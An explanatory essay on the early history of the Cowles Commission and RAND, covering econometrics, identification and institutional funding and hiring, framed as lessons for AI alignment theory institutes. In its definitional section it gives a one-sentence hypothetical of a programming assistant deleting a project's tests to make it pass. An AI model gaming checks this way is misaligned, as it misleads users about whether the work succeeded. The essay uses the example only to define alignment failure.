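# What the Cowles Commission and early RAND can teach institutes for alignment theory

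## The two institutes and why alignment researchers look to them

Between 1932 and the early 1960s, staff and visitors at two American research institutes, the Cowles Commission for Research in Economics and the RAND Corporation, worked out much of the mathematics that economists and military planners have used since. Econometrics, game theory, linear programming and modern general equilibrium theory all took much of their present form at one of the institutes or through exchanges between them. Over the past decade or so, a few independent groups have tried to build a theory of similar depth for making sure that AI systems do what people intend. The two older institutes are an obvious place for these groups and their funders to look for advice.

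### Cowles and early RAND

Alfred Cowles 3rd, an investment adviser in Colorado Springs and heir to a newspaper family, founded the Cowles Commission in 1932. The crash of 1929 had embarrassed stock market forecasters, and Cowles closed his own forecasting service and set out to learn whether mathematics and statistics could do better. According to Kapuria-Foreman, in *The Cowles Commission*, he offered $12,000 a year for a research organisation and agreed to cover the cost of a journal, and in return the Econometric Society, a two-year-old association of mathematically minded economists, sponsored the Commission and appointed its advisory council. Cowles began with a staff of four. In 1939 the Commission moved to the University of Chicago, where its members did most of the work it is known for, and in 1955 it moved to Yale University and became the Cowles Foundation. Until the move to Yale,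 it depended on annual donations. Yale insisted on an endowment, according to Dimand and Rivot (2020), in *The Cowles Commission and the Emerging Chicago School*.

The U.S. Army Air Forces, soon to become the Air Force, wanted to keep civilian scientists working on military questions after the Second World War, so it gave the Douglas Aircraft Company in Santa Monica, California, a contract for "Project RAND" (short for research and development). INFORMS's *RAND Corporation*, a history from the professional society for operations research, dates the project to December 1945 and its first report, on artificial satellites, to May 1946. In 1948 RAND left Douglas and became an independent non-profit corporation, still funded by the Air Force. The Ford Foundation made it an interest-free loan and guaranteed a bank loan, which together provided $1 million in operating capital, according to Philanthropy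 Roundtable's *Ford Helps Privatize RAND*. RAND was much bigger than Cowles. Louise Lee (2015), summarising a study by Mie Augier, James March and Andrew Marshall, gives 225 employees and a budget of $3.5 million in 1948. That budget was roughly 290 times what Alfred Cowles had offered sixteen years earlier, without adjusting for inflation. By 1962 RAND had 1,100 employees and more than $20 million a year. "Early RAND" usually means the period before that growth had changed the institute; the philosopher Nicholas Rescher puts its great decade at 1948 to 1958.

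### The theories they left, and the one that alignment researchers want

Cowles is best known for econometrics, the use of statistics to estimate and test economic theories. An econometrician might use past prices and sales to estimate how much less wheat people buy when its price rises by 10%. The Commission's economists developed methods for making such estimates when several quantities determine one another, as price and quantity do in a market. They later studied general equilibrium, a set of prices at which supply equals demand in every market at once. Members of the group also wrote founding works on social choice (how to combine many people's preferences into one collective ranking) and portfolio choice (how to spread money over risky investments).

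RAND's most famous subject was game theory, the mathematics of choices whose outcomes depend on what others choose. A footballer taking a penalty faces such a choice, since whether to shoot left depends on which way the goalkeeper will dive. The mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern had published their book on game theory in 1944, before RAND existed, and RAND's mathematicians developed the theory further. People at both institutes contributed to decision theory, the study of rational choice by a single agent under uncertainty, such as a farmer deciding whether to insure a crop before knowing whether it will hail. RAND's researchers also did much to develop linear programming, which finds the best value of a linear objective under linear constraints (the cheapest way to ship goods from several factories to several shops, for example). They produced the standard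 treatments of dynamic programming, a way of solving long chains of decisions, and of flows through networks. Systems analysis, RAND's method of comparing whole weapon systems or strategies by cost and effect, was closer to what the Air Force was paying for.

Alignment means making an AI system pursue what its developers or users intend, including in situations its training did not cover. If a user tells a programming assistant to make software pass its tests, and the assistant deletes the tests, alignment has failed. Anton Korinek and a co-author call this the direct alignment problem. They distinguish it from social alignment, which concerns a system's effects on wider groups or society and which they treat as largely a matter for governance. The institutes for alignment theory work mainly on the direct problem.

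Alignment theory is mathematical and conceptual work on what agents, goals and learning are, with the aim of supporting guarantees about AI systems. An example would be a theorem stating when a system that has learned to seek reward will still let its operators switch it off. Agent foundations is the branch of alignment theory that studies idealised reasoning and decision-making agents. One of its questions is how an ideal reasoner with limited time should assign probabilities to mathematical statements it has not yet proved. In much of this work, researchers start from the rational agent of decision theory and game theory and look for what that model leaves out. Alignment theory is therefore connected to Cowles and RAND partly because some of its tools came from them.

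### What counts as lasting theory

Here, a theory counts as lasting if people still teach or use its results decades later, whatever the sponsor wanted from the work. Judging by the sponsor's wishes would give the wrong answer for Cowles. Alfred Cowles hoped for better predictions of the stock market, and the research did nothing for his business affairs, as Düppe and Weintraub (2013) point out in *Siting the New Economic Science*. Yet the HET Website, a reference site on the history of economic thought, traces the methods of estimation and hypothesis testing used in economics today to the Commission's early concerns. RAND's 1946 satellite report was far-sighted engineering and the Air Force benefited from it, but it was a design study rather than a theory.

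Results can also last outside the field that produced them. In June 1949 Cowles held a conference on the mathematics of allocating resources. Düppe and Weintraub observe that only a few of the models discussed there ended up in economics textbooks. The simplex algorithm, George Dantzig's procedure for solving linear programmes, was not among them, but it entered engineering and business courses, which still counts as lasting. A rule for handling very large systems of equations, which Harry Markowitz published at RAND in 1957, also counts. INFORMS describes it as still in wide use, though probably few people outside numerical computing have heard of it.

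A theory can pass the test without being true. Expected utility theory holds that a rational agent picks the option whose possible outcomes have the highest average value, weighted by probability. Jacob Marschak, who ran research at Cowles from 1943 to 1948, was an early supporter. Moscati (2016) finds that the theory dominated economists' analysis of individual decisions under risk from the early 1950s to the 1990s. Students still learn it, although critics have since found many problems with it.

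Alignment theory is too young for the test, which takes decades. The nearest substitute is to ask whether researchers outside the group that produced a result already teach it or build on it. That question is useful and probably the best available, but anyone who relied on it in the Cowles Commission's early years would have underrated the Commission's work. Many of the works that later earned Nobel prizes were outside the mainstream of economics when the Commission sponsored them, according to Dimand (2019), in *The Cowles Commission and Foundation for Research in Economics*.

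### Four points of comparison

An institute can copy some of another's arrangements, though not its luck or its historical moment. Four of these arrangements are concrete enough to compare across eighty years.

Alfred Cowles funded the Cowles Commission a year at a time. The Air Force funded RAND under a contract that let RAND start its own studies and turn down requests that did not suit its staff, two unusual freedoms described in Invention & Technology's *How Rand Invented The Postwar World*.

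Cowles hired European economists who had fled the continent's political turmoil. Takami (2019), in *The Role of the Cowles Commission and RAND Corporation in Transforming Mathematical Economics*, credits their arrival with transforming the commission. RAND often hired clever friends and former colleagues whom its own researchers recommended.

Meetings include anything that brings researchers into regular contact. In the 1930s the Commission ran summer conferences in Colorado that lasted nearly all of July. John Williams, the head of RAND's mathematics department, planned its 1953 headquarters around courtyards so that people from different fields, such as economists and physicists, would run into each other as they crossed the building.

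The choice of problems covers who decides what the staff work on and how closely that work must relate to the sponsor's concerns. When Marschak took over at Cowles, he concentrated its work on one class of economic models. RAND's researchers had more say in what they studied, within a broad military purpose. This is the hardest of the four points to study, because institutes publish what they finished and seldom record the problems they decided not to pursue.

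### Why the comparison tempts, and how it can mislead

Both institutes began with a small group and a practical problem that existing theory could not handle. For Cowles the problem was the crash and the Depression, and for RAND it was war in the nuclear age. Alignment researchers are also few, and many of them think that time is short. *How Hard a Problem Is Alignment?*, an essay on the Alignment Forum, a website for such researchers, gives one writer's guess that the work is 10 to 20 per cent done and not on track to be finished before AI far surpasses human ability. The essay also says that no one knows how hard alignment is, and that this uncertainty explains much of the very wide variation among experts.

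The concepts are unsettled too. The AI company Anthropic wrote in 2025 that measurements of alignment in the most advanced models focused on relatively surface-level properties. *What just happened?*, a retrospective by a member of the alignment community, praises the field's earnestness but finds no widely shared definition under which "alignment research" is robustly good for the world. Researchers who cannot yet say what they ought to measure are understandably drawn to the story of a few dozen theorists who sorted out the concepts that their successors used for half a century.

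The economist Scott Wallsten makes the comparison with RAND explicitly, though for AI governance rather than alignment theory. In the Technology Policy Institute's *Building the Analytical Infrastructure for Governing Frontier AI Development* (2026), he argues that over about fifteen years RAND and affiliated researchers supplied the vocabulary of nuclear strategy, such as deterrence and second-strike capability, and that AI governance has no comparable vocabulary. He proposes an institute of about fourteen resident scholars with roughly $12 million a year. His design is not much like RAND's, however. He wants an irrevocable endowment to separate the funder from the research, whereas early RAND depended on a contract from one military patron. Anyone who admires what RAND's people produced but rejects the terms on which they worked has to say which of the old arrangements mattered.

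Historians write about Cowles and RAND largely because they succeeded, so it is difficult to tell from these two cases what makes an institute succeed. Suppose, with invented numbers, that forty small institutes of the period had a patient patron and a summer conference, and that two of them produced lasting theory. A reader who knew only those two might well conclude that the patron and the conference caused their success, even though only one in twenty institutes with both features succeeded. A funder needs to know how often institutes with a given feature succeed, which requires information about the failures, and historians never wrote about most of those.

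Coyne and Bills (2018) raise a related doubt about RAND in *Overlooked Costs of War-Related Public Research*. They discuss Rescher's count, in which about 50 of some 135 research professionals at early RAND achieved outstanding success. That proportion is remarkable, but Coyne and Bills warn against judging a discipline's advances apart from their long-term effects, since government influence can distort a field in ways that take years to appear. It is also unclear what those 50 people would have done elsewhere, though some would surely have done well anywhere.

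The two institutes were also not independent of each other. RAND paid for Cowles research on the allocation of resources from January 1949. Takami recounts that Kenneth Arrow, a young economist at Cowles, conceived his theory of social choice while visiting RAND in the summer of 1948. Whatever favoured mathematical social science in the United States after the war favoured both institutes, so together they provide rather less evidence than two separate cases would.

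The institutes' own less successful periods offer a partial remedy, though the sample is small. In the 1930s Cowles already had its patron and its summer conferences, but its staff pursued scattered interests, and for two years it had no research director. According to the account that Lee summarises, RAND lost much of its inventiveness as it grew nearly fivefold. RAND took in over $350 million in 2022, yet an article from the magazine *Asterisk*, excerpted by Bunk, still judges its present work less influential than its early achievements. Comparing an institute with itself at different dates holds some things fixed, such as the name and often the patron, while the staff, the problems and the results change.

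## Cowles from 1932 to 1942, a patron and a journal without a research programme

In the summer of 1931 Alfred Cowles wanted to study the stock market with more variables than he knew how to handle. A friend who ran a tuberculosis laboratory in Colorado Springs suggested multiple correlation, which measures how closely one quantity follows a combination of several others. The friend sent him to Harold Davis, a mathematics professor at Indiana University. Cowles asked Davis whether it was possible to compute a multiple correlation with 24 variables. Davis recommended punch-card machines, according to Kapuria-Foreman. He also suggested that Cowles contact the Econometric Society and perhaps pay for a journal.

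### The offer to the Econometric Society

The Society badly wanted a journal but had no workable plan for one. Cowles met its president, the Yale economist Irving Fisher, on 18 October 1931 and wrote out an offer in Fisher's office. *Trygve Haavelmo at the Cowles Commission* (Bjerkholt 2013) reconstructs the deal from letters. Cowles would turn his advisory business into a non-profit research foundation and take most of his guidance on research from the Society, and the Society would get its journal, *Econometrica*. Fisher liked the idea at once. The Society's leading European members were less enthusiastic. They voted to accept the offer but rejected the name Cowles had proposed, the Econometric Foundation. The Society had $21 when Cowles took over as its treasurer in 1932.

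The five members of the Commission's advisory council worked in New Haven, New York, London and Oslo. The most active was Ragnar Frisch, the Norwegian economist who edited *Econometrica* and had coined the word "econometrics". At first he served as a consultant in place of a research director, but he came to Colorado only three times, in 1932, 1934 and 1937.

### The test of the forecasters

Cowles hoped to find forecasters who could predict share prices and learn from them which economic theories or statistical practices were sound, as he explained in a passage quoted on the finance blog The Irrelevant Investor. He read his paper on the results, *Can Stock Market Forecasters Forecast?*, to a joint meeting of the Econometric Society and the American Statistical Association in December 1932 and published it in 1933.

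Cowles studied 45 professional agencies, some of which picked individual shares while others predicted the movements of the whole market. He also examined the record of William Peter Hamilton, a long-serving editor of the *Wall Street Journal*. The figures below come from Novel Investor's *Seeking the Elusive Market Oracle*, which reproduces the paper's conclusions.

| Forecasters | Period | Forecasts | Result |
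|---|---|---|---|
| 16 financial services | January 1928 to July 1932 | About 7,500 recommendations of individual shares | 1.43% a year worse than the average share |
| 20 fire insurance companies | 1928 to 1931 | Their selections of securities | 1.20% a year worse than the general run of shares |
| 24 financial publications | January 1928 to June 1932 | Direction of the whole market | 4% a year worse than the average random record |
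| William Peter Hamilton | 1904 to 1929 | 90 calls on changes in the market | 45 right, 45 wrong; 12% a year, against 15.5% for the Dow Jones shares |

Cowles compared the real records with random ones because the best of 24 records can look good by chance. He made up 24 imaginary forecasters who made random choices at random intervals. The historian Walter Friedman, quoted in Pacific Standard's *The Goofy Origins and Dismal Track Record of Modern Economic Forecasting*, describes him shuffling cards and drawing one. The most successful publications did no better than the luckiest imaginary forecasters, while the least successful did worse than the unluckiest. In 1931, when the market fell by 54%, bullish forecasts outnumbered bearish ones by sixteen to three.

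Later researchers found a flaw in how Cowles judged Hamilton, which was that he compared raw returns without adjusting for risk. An investor who sometimes leaves the market on a forecaster's advice takes less risk than one who holds shares throughout, so a somewhat lower return may still be a good result. Brown, Goetzmann and Kumar (1998), in *The Dow Theory*, adjusted for risk and found that Hamilton's calls had paid off after all. Dimand and Veloce (2010), in *Alfred Cowles and Robert Rhea on the Predictability of Stock Prices*, point out that Rhea, another market writer, had published a similar objection in 1933. They add that when Cowles repeated his study in 1944, he accepted that the long success of one forecaster, whom he did not name, could not be chance. Neither correction changes the finding that the forecasters did poorly on average.

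The study was good statistics, but its result was negative. Cowles had planned to learn from successful forecasters and had found almost none.

### A small staff with separate projects

Two of the first employees, the economist William Nelson and the statistician Forrest Danson, came from Cowles's investment firm. Davis worked part-time. Nelson also taught at Colorado College, helped to edit *Econometrica* and wrote a statistics textbook with Davis. He died in 1936, aged 36. The first research director, the mathematician Charles Roos, arrived in 1934 or 1935 (the accounts differ) and left in January 1937.

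These people worked on topics that had little in common. Cowles compiled indexes of share prices, and Davis analysed time series. Edward Chapman, a tuberculosis researcher, studied the effect of climate on the disease, at first with Cowles. Dickson Leavens wrote about silver money, while Gerhard Tintner, one of the fellows, moved between income distribution, monopoly and the statistical theory of errors. Each project might have been worth doing, but it is hard to see how a result about silver could have helped Tintner with monopoly.

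The publications reflect the same problem. Roos wrote the first two Cowles monographs, but Bjerkholt notes that neither contained research done at the Commission. The first was a collection of essays from before 1932, and Roos had written the second while employed by the National Recovery Administration, a New Deal agency. The third, Cowles's share indexes for 1871 to 1937, was the Commission's own work but was largely descriptive. Cowles and his colleague Herbert Jones reported in 1937 that changes in share prices were not purely random. In 1960 Cowles himself helped to show that part of this finding came from the way he and Jones had averaged their data, as Dimand and Veloce recount.

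### Summer conferences and cheap fellowships

The Commission's most successful activity in Colorado was the conference it held each summer from 1935 to 1940. The Econometric Society's own meetings lasted a weekend, and several papers shared a session. In Colorado Springs each paper had half a day, according to Dimand (2021) in *The Cowles Summer Research Conferences on Economics and Statistics 1935-1940*, and the Commission published summaries that averaged three single-spaced pages. Participants slept in the college dormitories and hiked together. They included Irving Fisher, Frisch, the economist Joseph Schumpeter, and the statisticians R. A. Fisher, Harold Hotelling and Corrado Gini. More than 100 visitors came in 1939.

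Dimand argues that these meetings built a community for mathematical economics when only a small minority of economists was interested in it. The 1939 conference supports his argument. The young Norwegian economist Trygve Haavelmo met the mathematician Abraham Wald there for the first time and renewed his acquaintance with Jacob Marschak, then director of Oxford's Institute of Statistics. The three, none of whom was then working in Colorado Springs, stayed on afterwards for an informal colloquium on statistical testing and estimation. Their discussions contributed to the theory on which Marschak later built the Commission's research.

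Wald was at the Commission briefly in 1938. It offered fellowships at $1,000 a year, which suited young Europeans and refugees who could live on very little. In November 1937 the Dutch economist Jan Tinbergen told Frisch that Wald, then based in Vienna, would like to work at the Commission. Frisch wrote to Cowles, who immediately made an offer. Wald hesitated because he could not afford the fare, and asked Cowles to keep the place open until June. In March 1938 Germany annexed Austria. Wald, who was Jewish, collected his travel documents in Romania, sailed from Cherbourg, and reached Colorado in time for the July conference. The Commission had helped an exceptional mathematician escape from Europe but had nothing to keep him with, and by the end of September he had left for Columbia University, where Hotelling had arranged a short-term fellowship.

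### The failed search for a director

After Roos resigned, Cowles wanted a director who could make the Commission better known. Frisch's first choice was Tinbergen, who was interested but busy with a study for the League of Nations. Davis filled in until August 1937. Cowles wanted to assess Marschak and Theodore Yntema, a statistics professor at the University of Chicago's business school, so he invited both to that summer's conference and paid Marschak $400 to come from Oxford. Cowles and Frisch went on discussing candidates by letter for most of a year.

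Carl Christ, who wrote the Commission's official history in 1952, thought the search for a director failed because nobody suitable wanted to live so far from the large universities. Isolation surely mattered, but judging by the letters Bjerkholt found, money was the more immediate obstacle in Marschak's case. Some months after the conference, Cowles sounded him out and mentioned a salary of $8,000. Cowles was counting on a grant from the Rockefeller Foundation, one of the few bodies that paid for such research. The Foundation turned him down, and in April 1938 he withdrew the tentative offer, citing the refusal and poor business conditions. He then considered an Italian exile in Egypt at $5,000 or $6,000, but the timing did not suit, and the Commission carried on without a director. Its entire income in 1939 was $27,000, so Marschak's salary would have taken about 30% of it.

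It is uncertain whether Marschak would have come. A visitor to Oxford early in 1938 reported that Marschak had no intention of going to America, but that April he applied for a fellowship to go there. The isolation was also partly Cowles's choice. Dimand and Rivot mention that in 1937 he declined an invitation from two Yale economists, one of them the provost, to move the Commission to Yale.

### Frisch's memorandum of 1937

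Halfway through the 1937 conference, Frisch gave Cowles a nine-page memorandum on what the next director should do. He wrote that the Commission pursued only one large project systematically, the analysis of share prices, and that its other studies were individual and independent. In Bjerkholt's reading, Frisch thought that the Commission needed a research programme more than a director, and that the programme should guide the choice of director. Frisch still wanted a first-rate econometrician in charge.

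Frisch proposed that the staff work together on "economic control", meaning the study of a policy's direct and remote effects before anyone adopts it. If a government raises wages, for example, workers have more to spend, which may increase employment, but firms face higher costs, which may reduce it. An economist who studies one effect at a time cannot tell which will be larger. He therefore wanted a system of simultaneous equations, in which all the variables influence one another, and estimates of the size of each influence.

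The most original part of the memorandum was a distinction between two kinds of relation. Frisch called a relation structural, or autonomous, if it stays the same when some other relation in the economy changes. A time-shape relation is a pattern in the data that several structural relations produce together. A wheat market makes a simple illustration (it is not Frisch's own). Buyers respond to this year's price, and farmers decide how much to plant from last year's:

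- quantity demanded = a − b × this year's price
- quantity supplied = c + d × last year's price

If the market clears, the two quantities are equal, and rearranging gives

- this year's price = (a − c)/b − (d/b) × last year's price.

A statistician who has only past prices can estimate this last equation, a time-shape relation. If b is 2 and d is 1, a price one dollar higher last year goes with a price 50 cents lower this year. Suppose a new farm policy then halves the farmers' response, so that d is 0.5. The 50 cents becomes 25, even though the buyers behave as before, and price predictions based on the old pattern would be wrong. The statistician also can't work out the structural equations from prices alone, since b = 4 and d = 2 would also give 50 cents.

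Frisch warned that people with great mathematical skill and no understanding of economics were apt to blunder here. Where the available statistics could not reveal the structural relations, he suggested experiments or special inquiries, which might be the only way to find them. He wanted most of the effort to go into theory and coordinating existing facts, and only a small part into collecting new ones. His list of variables included employment, wages, credit, interest rates, saving and investment. He would rather study them all together, roughly, with an index number for each, than describe one of them in full detail. He also saw the work as a way to train people, because hardly anyone yet had the necessary mix of economics, mathematics and statistical experience.

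Bjerkholt considers Frisch far ahead of most econometricians of the time and credits him with ideas that people often attribute to Haavelmo. But the plan had little visible effect in Colorado. Cowles did not hire a director to carry it out, and Wald and another new fellow, who arrived in 1938, worked on their own topics.

### The move to Chicago

Cowles's father died in January 1939, and Cowles had to go to Chicago to look after the family's businesses. On 6 February he met Robert Hutchins, president of the University of Chicago, and confirmed their understanding by letter the same day. The Commission would bring its income of $27,000 for 1939, presumably a similar sum for 1940, its staff of nine, and the offices of the Econometric Society and *Econometrica*. In return the university would provide free offices, appoint the research director and two research associates to its faculty, and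 pay about half their salaries for part-time teaching. Its trustees approved within a week. An administrator calculated that the university would gain six units of teaching and save $2,652 a year.

Kapuria-Foreman lists other explanations for the move, including the difficulty of finding a director and a change in Colorado's tax laws. The death of Cowles's father probably decided the timing, since Cowles had turned Yale down only two years before. But Bjerkholt suspects that the offer was too well prepared to have been a sudden idea.

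Cowles's letter to Hutchins called for a director who was "one of the ablest men in the world", but the job went to Yntema. Hutchins admitted that he had deliberately not asked the economics department whether it would like "a big man" from abroad, because he was sure it would say yes. He preferred to give a local man a trial and leave room for a more eminent successor. This was a cautious way to settle a new institute into a university, and it postponed the problem Frisch had raised.

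The Commission moved in September 1939, and the university's support soon came with conditions. In May 1940 the dean of social sciences objected to the Commission applying to the Rockefeller Foundation on its own, and wanted its requests to go through his division's research committee. Dimand and Rivot note that a committee named by the university also replaced the advisory council that the Econometric Society had chosen. Yntema was often away on war work after the United States entered the war, and he resigned in September 1942. The next month the head of the economics department warned Hutchins that without an outstanding new director they might soon have a "white elephant". The university chose Marschak, more than four years after Cowles had first tried to hire him.

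## Cowles from 1943 to 1948 and the making of econometrics

Marschak started as research director on 1 January 1943. Half the research staff had left for war work or other public service, and he inherited a study of price controls that he did not much want to run. Within two years he had a small team working on a single problem, how to estimate economic relations that hold at the same time. Frisch had asked the Commission for something of the kind in 1937. The statistical approach came from Frisch's former assistant, Trygve Haavelmo.

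### Haavelmo's probability approach

Economists in the 1930s routinely fitted regression lines, but many saw no place for probability theory in this work. Probability seemed to require repeated, independent trials, like tosses of a coin, whereas the economic conditions of 1931 occurred only once and affected those of 1932. Haavelmo replied in *The Probability Approach in Econometrics* (1944) that an economist could treat the whole run of data as a single draw from one joint probability distribution, which doesn't require the years to be independent. The economist writes a theory as a set of equations, adds to each a random disturbance that stands for everything the theory leaves out, and works out what distribution of data the equations imply. The economist can then assess how probable the actual data would be if the theory were true.

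He argued in part that economists already relied on probability without admitting it. As *Econométrie et Machine Learning* (2017) summarises the point, averages, standard errors and correlation coefficients can support inferences only if a probability model can describe the process that generated the data.

Haavelmo wanted econometrics to help with policy as well as science, according to *Econometrics For Decision Making* (2019). He compared the scientific aim to astronomy, which predicts the positions of planets that astronomers cannot move, and the policy aim to planning, which requires knowing what will happen after a deliberate change. The last chapter of his 1944 essay used a framework of Wald's for choosing a prediction. But Haavelmo struggled to work out what a decision-maker should do when every model is only an approximation, and much of the later criticism of econometric models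 concerns this problem.

The essay owed something to luck. Haavelmo had come to the United States for about nine months. In November 1939 he told Frisch that he had more or less given up hope of a fellowship, and two days later he heard that the Rockefeller Foundation had awarded him one. Without it, Bjerkholt points out, he would have been back in Norway before the German attack of April 1940. Wald helped him with the mathematics, partly during a month at a remote fishing spot in Maine. The first version, from 1941, circulated in perhaps fewer than 100 copies. Marschak got the revised version into print. The Commission's monograph series did not take outside authors, so Marschak made Haavelmo, who was working for the Norwegian authorities in New York, a research associate. Wartime paper rationing then ruled out a monograph, and *Econometrica*, which had paper to spare, published the essay.

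### Identification in a wheat market

In 1943 Haavelmo had also published a shorter article on what goes wrong when an economist fits one relation at a time. A wheat market with invented numbers shows the problem. Let q be the quantity sold and p the price:

- demand: q = a − bp + u
- supply: q = c + dp + v

The disturbance u covers chance shifts in what buyers want, and v covers chance shifts in what farmers produce. Both average zero, and they are independent of each other. Each year's price and quantity satisfy both equations, so

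- p = (a − c + u − v) / (b + d)
- q = (ad + bc + du + bv) / (b + d)

The slope in a regression of q on p is their covariance (a measure of how far they move together) divided by the variance of p (a measure of its spread). In this market that comes to

- slope = (d·var(u) − b·var(v)) / (var(u) + var(v))

This is a weighted average of the supply slope, d, and the demand slope, −b. The regression gives the demand curve if only supply shifts and the supply curve if only demand shifts. When b = d = 1 and the variances are equal, the regression slope is 0. The table shows such a market, with a = 10, c = 2, and shifts of 2 up or down in each curve.

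| Demand shift u | Supply shift v | Price | Quantity |
|---|---|---|---|
| +2 | +2 | 4 | 8 |
| +2 | −2 | 6 | 6 |
| −2 | +2 | 2 | 6 |
| −2 | −2 | 4 | 4 |

Each extra dollar leads buyers to buy one unit less, but the average quantity is 6 whether the price is 2, 4 or 6. The regression line is therefore flat, and a statistician might conclude that buyers ignore the price.

In November 1944, Haavelmo told the Dutch economist Tjalling Koopmans that ordinary regression might give an excellent estimate of a particular demand equation. But he objected to fitting every relation this way, because an economist who did so would sooner or later need assumptions that contradicted each other. In the wheat market, regression suits the demand equation only if price is unrelated to u, and the supply equation only if price is unrelated to v. These conditions can't both hold, because u and v are the only things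 that make the price vary.

A longer record of prices and quantities would not help. If u and v follow normal (bell-shaped) distributions, the data can reveal at most five numbers: the averages and variances of price and quantity, and their covariance. The model has six unknowns, which are a, b, c, d and the variances of u and v. Suppose both variances are 4, as in the table. A second market with a = 14, b = 2, c = 4, d = 0.5, var(u) = 10 and var(v) = 2.5 would give the same five numbers. Yet a tax of one dollar a unit would cut sales by 0.5 in the first market and 0.4 in the second. Christ (1951), in *A Test of an Econometric Model for the United States, 1921-1947*, points out that structures that fit the same data usually have different policy implications.

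Econometricians call this the problem of identification, and the usual solution is outside knowledge. Suppose that rainfall, z, affects the harvest but not how much wheat people want at a given price. The supply equation becomes q = c + dp + gz + v, and demand stays as it was. If g = 2, an extra inch of rain in the first market lowers the price by 1 and raises the quantity by 1. In the second market it lowers the price by 0.8 and raises the quantity by 1.6. The ratio of the two changes is −1 in one case and −2 in the other, which is −b each time. In general,

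- b = −cov(q, z) / cov(p, z)

This works only if rainfall is unrelated to u and has no place in the demand equation. These data can't confirm that, so the economist has to rely on knowledge of wheat. Rainfall here is an instrumental variable. *Instrumental Variables* (2014) treats supply and demand as the classic example of the method, and says that simultaneous equations are also at the core of statisticians' confusion about it. The statistician Dawid wrote in 1984 that he despaired of ever understanding the logic of simultaneous equations well enough to tackle them.

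### Order, rank and two kinds of maximum likelihood

The Commission's researchers worked out rules for models with many equations. They distinguished jointly dependent variables, which the model determines for the current year, from predetermined variables, which come from outside the model or from earlier years. The order condition, as Christ states it, is that an equation must leave out enough of the predetermined variables that appear elsewhere in the model. The number left out must be at least the number of jointly dependent variables in the equation, minus one. The demand equation contains two jointly dependent variables, price and quantity, so it must leave out one predetermined variable, and it leaves out rainfall. The supply equation leaves out none and fails. It would need something that shifts demand alone, such as buyers' incomes. (The rule assumes no knowledge of how the disturbances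 are related. Since u and v are independent here, an economist who knew b could in fact work out d.)

The order condition is necessary but not sufficient, because a variable left out of one equation might have no effect in the others either. The rank condition covers this case by using a table of the missing variables' coefficients in the model's other equations, with one row for each equation. The equation is identified if no row is a combination of the others. The wheat market has only one other equation and one missing variable, so the table is the single number g, which must not be zero. The rank condition is harder to check because the coefficients are unknown. Christ expected failures to show up later as very imprecise estimates.

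Once the equations are identified, they can be estimated by maximum likelihood, which picks the parameter values that would have made the observed data most probable. The full-information version estimates all the equations together and uses every restriction in the model. It makes the best use of the data if the whole model is right, but the calculations were very heavy for the machines of the 1940s, and a mistake in one equation can spoil the estimates of the others. The limited-information version estimates one equation at a time and needs only a list of the predetermined variables from the rest of the model.

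The minutes of a February 1946 staff meeting record how the team compared the two methods. The methods were equivalent for linear models in which every equation was just identified. If some equations had more restrictions than they needed for identification, the one-equation method lost information, while the team presumed that the full method was completely efficient. If some equations were unknown, only the one-equation method could work. This last case mattered a great deal in practice because economists are often unsure about parts of their models.

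### Marschak's recruits

In June 1943 Marschak wrote to Wald that solid econometric work needed three or four types of people: an economic theorist, a mathematician, an expert on sources of facts, and someone to manage the computing. He hired accordingly, using whatever posts and money he could find. The details below come from Bjerkholt.

| Recruit | Joined | How Marschak got them |
|---|---|---|
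| Leonid Hurwicz | On the staff from 1942 | Kept his link with the Commission after moving to Iowa State College in 1944, and came back for a year on a Guggenheim fellowship |
| Tjalling Koopmans | July 1944 | Wrote to Marschak about his post-war research plans and asked about Chicago; Marschak offered $2,500 a year plus part of a hoped-for grant |
| Herman Rubin | July 1944 | A Chicago mathematics student, aged 17, who replaced an assistant drafted into the military |
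| Lawrence Klein | November 1944 | Dinner at an Econometric Society meeting in Cleveland; three years' work if he won a fellowship for one of them |
| Theodore Anderson | November 1945 | Wald recommended him |
| Trygve Haavelmo | January 1946 | An agricultural economist at Chicago, Theodore Schultz, paid his $4,000 salary |
| Kenneth Arrow | April 1947 | Wald and Harold Hotelling recommended him |

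Wald never joined the Commission. In September 1943 Marschak offered him $3,500 a year, and Wald cabled back that he could not consider it without a faculty post. Early in 1944 the university offered him an associate professorship, but he stayed at Columbia, which promoted him. In April 1945 the university raised its offer to a full professorship at $8,000, and Columbia matched it. Hopes of hiring him rose again that autumn but collapsed just before Christmas. Bjerkholt is unsure whether Wald was bargaining skilfully or found it hard to decide. He still helped the Commission a great deal by assessing candidates for Marschak, coming to the conferences and contributing two papers to the team's main book.

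Marschak most wanted Wald and Haavelmo, but neither was in Chicago during the main effort of 1944 and 1945. The team that became famous consisted, to a fair extent, of his other choices.

### Money and control over hiring

The group was small. When Klein arrived, it consisted of Marschak, three research associates, and assistants who prepared data and did calculations. The core team at the staff meetings of February 1946 had eight people.

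Family money still paid for most of the Commission's own budget. In December 1944 Alfred Cowles assured the university that contributions would come to $20,000 a year for the next five years, but he would not commit himself legally because most of the money came from his relatives. He raised the figure to $25,000 early in 1947. Both sums were lower than the $27,000 the Commission had brought to Chicago in 1939. Marschak also planned to ask the Rockefeller Foundation for $10,000 a year, but outside money was hard to get for an institute with one wealthy patron. According to Dimand and Rivot, when the Foundation did make a grant, it was for work on resource allocation, not the study of economic fluctuations.

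A bigger donation from the family therefore can't explain the change since the 1930s. The Commission did have resources beyond its own budget, since the university paid part of some salaries and outside bodies paid for Haavelmo, Hurwicz's year and part of Klein's time. But the more obvious difference was that the staff now had a common problem. Marschak made this point to Hutchins in January 1947 when he asked for help with the finances. He wrote that the Commission had one large task to which every staff member was devoted, rather than separate studies by individuals on various subjects.

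He also defended the Commission's freedom to choose its own people. In December 1945 he told the university's new president that waiting for the economics department to approve each appointment would "utterly paralyze the administration of research". Departments looked for good teachers and a balance of subjects, while he needed specialists, some of whom were not economists. He could not offer job security, and he complained that short contracts made it hard to keep mature researchers and wasted money on training apprentices who soon left.

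### Staff meetings and the conference of January 1945

The team normally held two staff meetings a week, each on one or two draft papers. Seldom more than ten people attended, and someone took minutes. During a speaker's opening presentation, the others could interrupt only to ask for clarification, a custom Marschak had brought from the Econometric Society's European meetings. Seminars were less regular, dealt with papers closer to publication, and sometimes had outside speakers.

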